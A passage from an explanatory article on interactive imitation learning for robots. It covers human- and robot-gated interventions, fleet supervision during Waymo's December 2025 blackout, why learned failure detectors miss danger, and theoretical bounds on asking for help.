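Part of the delay comes from the network. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, collected figures from companies that run driverless cars. At most of the companies that answered, a signal took about 100 to 300 milliseconds on average to travel one way between a car and a remote worker. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the US, gave 150 milliseconds for its workers in the US and 250 for those overseas. One company reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting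 that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 14 metres per second. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, it would travel seven metres while the image and the reply were in transit. If the worker took five seconds to turn to the screen, understand the scene and choose an action, the car would travel another 70 metres. The one-second warning that Zhang and Cho tested with SafeDAgger would cover only 14 metres of that distance.

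Companies mostly avoid this problem by not handing over control at speed. According to the Markey report, remote workers generally answer a car's question or approve a plan, while the car's software continues to steer and brake. Tesla's workers can drive a car remotely, but only at 10 miles per hour or less. If a car can't reach a worker in time, it is often designed to pull over.

A quick answer from a remote worker can still be wrong. Federal investigators found that one of Waymo's cars illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, although all the companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Someone who joins in the middle of a drive sees only what the car sends and may have missed what happened just before.

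A human gate avoids part of the delay because the person is already watching. But the person still has to notice the problem, and people often wait until several errors have built up. Kelly and colleagues therefore warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where an expert can't quickly recognise danger and react. When danger develops within a second, neither kind of gate is enough, and the robot needs automatic protection such as emergency braking.

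### Sharing a few people among many robots

ThriftyDAgger's user study used a queue, so robots got help in the order they requested it. *Fleet-DAgger* replaces the queue with a ranking. All the robots share one policy, so a correction to one improves the others too. At each time step, the software assigns people to robots as follows.

1. It gives each robot a priority score based on the robot's state and the current policy.
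2. A person who is resetting a stuck robot finishes the reset. A person who is steering a robot continues for at least a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching.
3. When that time is up, the person stays if the robot still has high priority and is otherwise free to help another.
4. Each free person goes to the robot with the highest score among those without help.
5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

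Almost any gate can supply the score. The researchers tried ensemble disagreement alone and combined with ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success. Their own rule, C.U.R., gives priority first to robots that have failed and can't continue (such as a walking robot that has fallen over), then to robots in unfamiliar states, and then to those that seem likely to fail soon. Early in training, though, C.U.R. leaves fallen robots down and has people steer other robots, because a weak policy would soon fall again and steering the others produces more useful labels.

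The main experiment had 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, which were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The robots completed more tasks under C.U.R. than under any other rule, on two walking tasks and on one where a robot hand turned a cube. They also achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of supervisor time. C.U.R.'s advantage was smaller on the cube task, where it also needed more resets. The researchers suspect that the task was too hard for the robots at that stage, so quick resets gave them more chances to drop the cube.

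In a physical test, two people looked after four robot arms that pushed small blocks. C.U.R. again did best, but by a small margin. One problem was that people chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. This made the policy uncertain, and the software gave priority to robots that didn't need help.

*Fleet-DAgger* assumes that people can instantly switch between robots and understand each situation, which the user study suggests is optimistic. It also assumes that the robots are independent. If each of 100 robots needs help 5% of the time and their problems are unrelated, ten people are enough about 99% of the time. But if one event causes problems for all 100 at once, 90 robots have to wait, and a better ranking would only change which ones.

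### When every car asks at once

Waymo faced the problem of sharing a few people among many vehicles on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker gives advice and doesn't take control, so these requests are not DAgger interventions, but a fleet of robots trained with DAgger has to share its human supervisors in the same way.

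Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This caused a spike in requests and a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

The Voice of San Francisco reported on a city hearing about the incident in March 2026. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages among the just over 800 cars that had entered the blackout area, so some cars stopped more than once. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

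Stopping to wait for help is not always safe for a robot that blocks a road. When Waymo's cars stopped, people had to retrieve them by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency services struggled to reach the company, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

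Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but nobody outside the company can check, because Waymo and six competitors refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars ask for help. With the same staffing during the power cut, each worker would have had 11 cars to cover in the affected area, even if nobody had been covering other cities.

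Some of the stalled cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A ranking like Fleet-DAgger's could send a worker to the highest-scoring car even if that car can't move until another does.

Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a way to prioritise problems, which should help the most urgent cases. Probably more important, the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals don't need to send requests. One person's decision can then replace hundreds of separate requests, although a wrong decision would also affect hundreds of cars.

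A request budget like ThriftyDAgger's would not prevent such a spike, because its thresholds are based on states the robots have already visited. In a city-wide power cut, nearly every car may be in a state unlike those, and most could cross the thresholds within minutes.

### What developers of large policies do

Robot gates were designed to free people from watching the robot, but several recent projects that train large policies have people watch anyway. Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence used human-gated corrections to train $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a model that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. One of those colleagues, Balakrishna, had earlier helped develop the robot-gated methods LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger.

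In this method, the robot attempts a task, and people sometimes step in to correct a mistake, then record whether the attempt succeeded. A second network learns from these runs to predict how many steps remain until success. The software uses these predictions to mark which actions went better than expected, and the policy learns to favour those actions. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from both the corrections and the robot's own attempts, so they don't show how much the human gate contributed.

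*DeMaVLA*, which presents a clothes-folding model, gives two reasons for using a human gate. The expert doesn't have to label states continuously while control is mixed, and the corrections address the policy's actual failures. A gate like ThriftyDAgger's also avoids labelling under mixed control, but its corrections are useful only if its requests for help match real failures, whereas a person can recognise a badly folded shirt without a threshold.

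*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lets operators decide when to step in, but it changes what they do next by giving them two rules.

- The operator first brings the robot back to a familiar earlier state, and then shows it how to complete the current step.
- The run ends as soon as the operator has finished.

For example, if a robot misses the collar while putting a shirt on a hanger, an operator using HG-DAgger would usually continue from that awkward position. With RaC, the operator backs the hanger away from the shirt and tries again. The robot learns to back away too, which is easier than inserting the hanger from a bad angle because it can start the next attempt from many positions. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always back away, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed about 94% of the time.

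Ordinary demonstrations rarely include recovery behaviour. Hu and colleagues found it in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large set of robot recordings. They tested RaC on three physical tasks with a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box. RaC led to higher success rates than full demonstrations or HG-DAgger-style corrections, and success rose faster as they added data. They report that RaC outperformed the previous best method with a tenth of the data collection time.

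A person decides when to take over in both RaC and HG-DAgger, so that can't explain RaC's advantage. What the expert does after taking over also matters, and RaC's rules would allow a robot to call the operator. RaC also ends the run after each intervention, so it doesn't need a rule for when to return control. LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger both need such a rule and have to get it right.

*SteerUMI* (2026) collects data without a robot. People look for weaknesses in a large policy and demonstrate corrections with handheld devices, and the corrections go into the training data as in DAgger. No half-trained policy moves a robot during this process, so nobody has to decide when to take control from it.

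Teams probably use human gating partly because someone has to be near the robot anyway. During training, people put objects back in place, judge whether each attempt succeeded and stop the robot if it is about to break something. Watching for when to take over therefore takes little extra effort, and the team doesn't have to recalibrate a gate after every update to the model.

This reason no longer applies when one person has to supervise many robots, and research on robot gates continues with that case in mind. The evidence for these gates also seems to be improving, since AutoIntervene did better than operators who chose when to step in. Large policies may also already include part of a gate. Amin and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps remain. It can detect failures, and a sudden rise in its estimate could trigger a call for help.

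The two kinds of gate can also work together, as they did for Chernova and Veloso's simulated car. A team could start with one person watching each robot while the robot also asks for help. Before relying on the robot's gate alone, the team could find what it misses by reviewing the times when the person stepped in without being asked.

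## When does a gate miss danger?

A gate misses danger when the quantity it computes stays low as the robot approaches a dangerous state. This can happen when the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, or when the gate does not measure the relevant kind of harm. Because dangerous states are rare, most requests for help are likely to be false alarms even if the gate is accurate. Stronger theoretical guarantees exist, but they require either a great many requests or an accurate model of how the robot moves.

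### Networks that are wrong together

Ensemble gates depend on networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this on images in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five networks to recognise 200 kinds of object, then showed them images from other collections. On average, a disagreement threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images also flagged 79% of the familiar ones. A threshold on a single network's uncertainty that caught the same share of unfamiliar images flagged 62% of the familiar ones.

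The networks often agreed because they were all uncertain. If five networks each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50%, all five are uncertain, but their disagreement is zero. EnsembleDAgger's networks each output a single action with no measure of uncertainty, so its doubt test could not detect this shared uncertainty.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, studied networks that predict a number, much as a robot does when it chooses a steering angle. An ensemble of five networks learned to count cells in synthetic microscope images of 50 to 150 cells. Its error margins, which widen when the networks disagree, contained the right answer 90% of the time on similar images, but only about 59% of the time on images of 1 to 200 cells. The networks' errors had grown faster than their disagreement.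 Ensembles were still among the best methods tested, but none of the five main methods reached 90% on any of six real-world data sets.

Larger networks may make ensemble gates miss more danger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proposes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones, so separately trained copies differ less. If each network acted as the average of 25 independent smaller ones, a variance of 0.1 between networks would drop to 0.004, and a gate with a threshold of 0.02 would no longer call the expert. This is a hypothesis about large models, not a measured failure of a robot gate.

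The best reply comes from Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. Their method compares how two flow-matching networks would refine the same half-formed action:

$$D=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert u^{(1)}_s(x_s)-u^{(2)}_s(x_s)\bigr\rVert^2\,ds,$$

where $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished action), $x_s$ is the partly formed action, and $u^{(1)}_s$ and $u^{(2)}_s$ are the directions in which the two networks would move it. Two finished actions can differ because one goes left and the other right. Starting from the same $x_s$ removes much of that harmless variation.

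With two networks, balanced accuracy was 79% in simulations with altered scenes and 73% on a physical robot. Using four networks raised the physical robot's figure to 78%, but choosing an action took about 2.5 times as long as with one network. Across all the tests, the method did not flag 81% of successful runs and had a balanced accuracy of 72%, which implies that it caught only about 63% of failures. The networks started from the same pretrained model, so they may make the same mistakes.

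*RESETTLE* (2026) also supports using disagreement, here among one policy's proposals. Across six kinds of change, including lighting and camera angle, failed runs had more high-disagreement moments than successful ones. But Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found that disagreement was no better than chance at picking out the steps just before a failure. They measured disagreement differently, by slightly altering the image and comparing the resulting actions. They also compared steps within failed runs, so disagreement may help to identify which runs will fail, but not when.

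### Familiar states that leave no room for error

In Mahato and Ren's simulations, the large robot model OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs even with unaltered images. Some of those runs may have drifted into unfamiliar states, but others may have failed in states familiar enough to pass a novelty test.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate anyway. The run could no longer succeed unless the robot went back. But moving to the plate was a normal part of the task, so a gate that checked only the planned movement could easily have missed the failure.

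The opposite mistake is to treat every unfamiliar state as dangerous. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) changed the starting conditions of 1,400 simulated OpenVLA runs, and 751 still succeeded. A perfect novelty detector would have called for help in all 751 successful runs. Their detector caught 85% of the changes overall but only 61% of changes in the layout of objects.

ThriftyDAgger estimates risk in familiar states as well. VLA-Scope's second stage estimates the chance of failure from the robot's actions and the model's internal features, but only if the first stage has marked the start as unfamiliar. After 60 actions, the second stage gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 85% of the time. Zhu and colleagues tested the second stage on all 1,400 runs, including those the first stage would have excluded, so the combined system would miss more failures than this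 figure suggests.

### Failures missing from the training data

A learned risk estimate can also miss failures unlike any in its training data. If a failure happens once in 500 runs on average, there is an 82% chance that it will not happen in the first 100. The network then has to estimate the risk of the states leading up to that failure without any examples of it.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated SAFE, the detector that uses a large model's internal features, in one set of conditions. They then tested it on a physical robot with changes such as new objects, clutter and different lighting. For one policy, SAFE's average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.41. Flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. At a single threshold, a score of 0.41 would mean missing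 more than half of the failures.

To improve the detector, they added distractor objects and reworded instructions, ran the policy again and included the results in the detector's training and calibration data. This raised its F1 score to 0.54, still below the score for flagging every run. Flagging every run would be useless as a gate, but the comparison shows that the detector's judgments had little value in these conditions. For a second policy, the same changes raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for flagging every run.

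Xu and colleagues train their detectors only on successes, so they don't need examples of failure, which are scarce. This helps the detectors catch kinds of failure that nobody anticipated, but they tended to raise false alarms when conditions changed.

### Harm that the gate does not measure

ThriftyDAgger defines risk only in terms of whether the robot reaches its goal. Suppose one way of carrying a plate succeeds 99% of the time but knocks over a glass in 20% of attempts, while a slower way succeeds 90% of the time and breaks nothing. Ignoring the small discount, their risks are 0.01 and 0.10, so the gate is more likely to interrupt the slower, harmless way. This follows from the definition of risk in the paper by Hoque and colleagues, and the percentages are hypothetical.

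The gate could also estimate the probability of damage, as Recovery RL does for safety violations. Someone would have to define damage, provide a way to detect it and collect examples. Changing the goal to "plate delivered and nothing broken" would also work if the software keeps a record of any breakage.

A gate can also miss danger that its sensors don't pick up. If a person's hand is behind a box, the camera image may be the same as when no hand is there. A gate that uses only that image must then make the same decision in both cases, however well it is trained. Giving the gate earlier images helps only if one of them shows the hand. This point also comes from reasoning, not measurement.

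The usual response is to add an independent source of information, such as a force sensor or a second camera. A person standing nearby can also provide this information, which is an advantage of human gating. EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy test has some of the same benefit, because it uses the action of an expert who may know more about the scene than the novice.

Mahato and Ren tested a less severe sensor problem by covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 57% to 17%, with the same objects and rules for success. A simple classifier using the model's internal features picked out many of the steps just before failure. But unlike the hidden hand, the rectangle was visible in the image. The classifier also did much worse when the camera image shifted instead.

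### Late requests and expert mistakes

A request for help is useful only if the expert still has time to act, but most tests of detectors measure how early an alarm comes rather than whether anyone could still recover. In the velocity comparison by Römer and colleagues, giving less credit for late alarms lowered the score from 79% to 65% in the altered simulations and from 73% to 58% on the physical robot. Their earlier detector, FIPER, can warn sooner, but with more false alarms.

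The expert can also make the wrong decision. The Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus had received incorrect information from a remote worker. If an expert has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident in each intervention, the chance of at least one accident in 100 interventions is about 9.5%. Needless requests can therefore add danger as well as work, because they take control from a robot that was doing well and give it to someone who may not yet understand the situation. The 9.5% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of how often this happens in gated training.

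A clumsy expert may be good enough if they are careful, but even a skilled expert must avoid unsafe actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier result by Kosoy in which a learner can eventually outperform its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

### Why most requests are false alarms

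Suppose 10 of the 10,000 states a robot visits are dangerous, and a gate catches 95% of the dangerous states but wrongly triggers in 1% of the safe ones. On average, it catches 9.5 dangerous states and misses 0.5. It also raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its requests for human control are justified.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the table, the gate's scores in safe and dangerous states are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width, spaced far enough apart to produce the figures above.

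| Threshold | Dangerous states missed | False alarms | Share of requests that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much higher | 4.0 | 1 | 86% |
| Higher | 1.9 | 10 | 45% |
| Original | 0.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Lower | 0.1 | 500 | 2% |

The original threshold may be tolerable on a slow robot. The human would get a request about every 90 seconds at one step a second, but every three seconds at 30 steps a second.

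Errors often come in clusters. One false alarm may cover 20 consecutive steps and cause only one interruption, while the ten dangerous steps may all belong to the same near-accident, which the gate either catches or misses. Requiring two high scores in a row, as *RESETTLE* does, removes some brief false alarms. If errors at successive steps were independent, this rule would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% and lower the catch rate only from 95% to about 90%. But consecutive camera images are nearly alike, so the actual benefit is likely to be much smaller.

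The gate in this example is also better than many real ones. It would score a random dangerous state above a random safe one 99.7% of the time. Mahato and Ren's classifier did so 97.2% of the time, measured within failed runs and on the same tasks and starting positions as its training data. Only about 35% of its warnings were correct, averaged over different thresholds. It issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run when the images were unaltered. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot often failed in such runs, but a supervisor would find it hard to handle that many.

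The problem is less severe early in training. If 1,000 of the 10,000 steps were dangerous, the same gate would make about 950 justified requests and 90 false ones. As the novice improves, justified requests become rare but false ones continue, so people may start to ignore the gate.

### What a guarantee would require

Menda and colleagues designed EnsembleDAgger to constrain the probability of failure, but did not prove a bound on it. They acknowledge that the doubt test alone allows arbitrarily large deviations from the expert's action in familiar states. A strict enough discrepancy limit would prevent these deviations, but how strict depends on the robot and its surroundings.

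Suppose every missed dangerous state leads to a crash. If the robot meets ten dangerous states and the gate has a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance of at least one crash is $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$. To bring that below 1%, the gate could miss only about 0.1% of dangerous states. Under the bell-curve assumption, it would then raise about 1,900 false alarms in 10,000 steps.

To be 95% confident that a gate misses fewer than 0.1% of dangerous states, testers would have to observe about 3,000 such states without a miss. If ten in every 10,000 steps were dangerous, that would take three million steps, and someone would have to identify every dangerous state independently of the gate. Retraining the robot or changing its surroundings could make the result out of date.

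Conformal prediction doesn't remove this requirement. Rajaprakash and colleagues use a version that sets its threshold from successful runs. If future successes resemble those runs, this limits how often the detector flags a successful run, but not how many failures it misses.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Learning theory usually assumes that a learner can make up for its mistakes later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. Let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in state $x$ at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe over $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is how far that product falls below the mentor's:

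$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi_{\text{exp}}(x_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t).$$

The learner never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. To learn anything about a new state, it needs some link between states. The paper assumes that advice for one state is nearly as safe in a similar state:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi_{\text{exp}}(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi_{\text{exp}}(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

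where $L$ limits how quickly the danger of using the wrong advice can grow with distance.

Even with this assumption, if the share of steps at which the learner asks for help falls to zero over time, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

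For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps, $L=1$ and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections get no answer, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each of which adds a 1-in-40,000 chance of catastrophe on average. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to belong to a known class of policies simple enough for a learner to master if mistakes were harmless.

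1. Train an ordinary learner on the mentor's answers and let it propose an action.
2. Ask the mentor at a small share of randomly chosen steps.
3. Also ask if no state within a distance $\varepsilon$ had an answer from the mentor that matches the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

Step 3 is stricter than an ordinary novelty test because it requires not just a nearby state, but one in which the mentor chose the same action. If the proposal is still wrong, it adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe, so with at most $R$ such mistakes, the total added is at most $L\varepsilon R$. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the bound on the danger from each mistake, but if $n$ numbers describe a state, it multiplies the bound on the requests from step 3 by $2^n$.

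The 2024 paper's bound on the number of queries grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues lowers this to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. It also extends the result to tasks without resets, in which actions permanently affect which states the learner can reach. The learner's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while the share of steps with a query approaches zero.

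These bounds can take an impractically long time to become useful. In the 2025 version, both the share of steps with a query and the bound on added danger shrink roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $n=1$, this factor reaches 1% after 100 million steps, or about 39 days at 30 steps a second. With $n=10$, it takes $10^{44}$ steps. A real robot might need far fewer queries than the worst case, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

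The theory also assumes that the mentor answers before the learner acts, so it leaves out takeover delays. Its guarantee compares the learner with the mentor, so it is nearly useless if the mentor often causes accidents. The main practical lesson for gates is that familiarity protects a robot only if states that look similar also call for similar actions. This condition may fail when a camera image looks nearly the same whether a gripper holds a glass firmly or loosely.

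### Using a model of the robot's movement

Engineers can get a different kind of guarantee if they have a model of how the robot moves. Reachability analysis computes the states from which some sequence of actions will avoid failure, even under the worst disturbance the model allows. The novice can act freely well inside this safe set, and a backup controller takes over near the edge. Menda and colleagues describe such a safety envelope as the ideal, citing work by Akametalu and colleagues that combines reachability with learning. They say that guarantees are much harder to make without a model.

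For example, a car travelling at speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. At 14 metres per second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, this is 14 metres. At 30 steps per second, the car travels about another half metre before the next decision, so the backup controller must brake when an obstacle is about 14.5 metres away. It can do this without a human or an estimate of the novice's confidence.

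The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the car needs 28 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. Engineers could assume the worst road conditions, but the car would then brake needlessly on a dry road. The system must also detect the obstacle, so a model of movement does not solve the problem of the hidden hand.

Computing the safe set can be difficult too. A grid with 100 values for position and 100 for speed has 10,000 states. A robot arm with seven joints needs an angle and a speed for each joint, which gives $10^{28}$ states at the same resolution. Approximations can reduce this number, but cloth and cables are harder still because they can take so many shapes.

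A sensible design would combine a model-based controller that prevents collisions and excessive force with a learned gate that hands control to a human when the robot is likely to fail at the task. The cable-routing experiment with ThriftyDAgger had a basic version of this, since software kept the gripper away from the pegs regardless of the gate's output.

### Safety after the human has gone

During training, a gate has to keep the novice and expert safe as a team. After deployment, the expert may be unavailable, and a request for help then has to trigger something else. An arm above an empty table can simply stop, but for a car at a junction or a robot holding a pan of hot oil, stopping may also be dangerous.

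A good safety record during gated training doesn't show that the novice is safe alone. The gate may have handed the hardest moments to the expert. The novice learned from the expert's actions at those moments but may rarely have had to carry them out itself. In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with help available but in only 73 of 100 without it.

The mentor cannot leave under the theory of asking for help either, because the total number of queries keeps growing even as the share of steps with a query falls. With $n=1$ and the same simplifications as before, a robot would make about a million queries in its first 100 million steps and another 680,000 in the next 100 million. A model-based backup controller can work without a human, but it protects only against the dangers in its model. Before removing the expert, engineers have to test the novice without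 interventions, in a place where its failures can do little damage, to find out how often it causes other kinds of harm.
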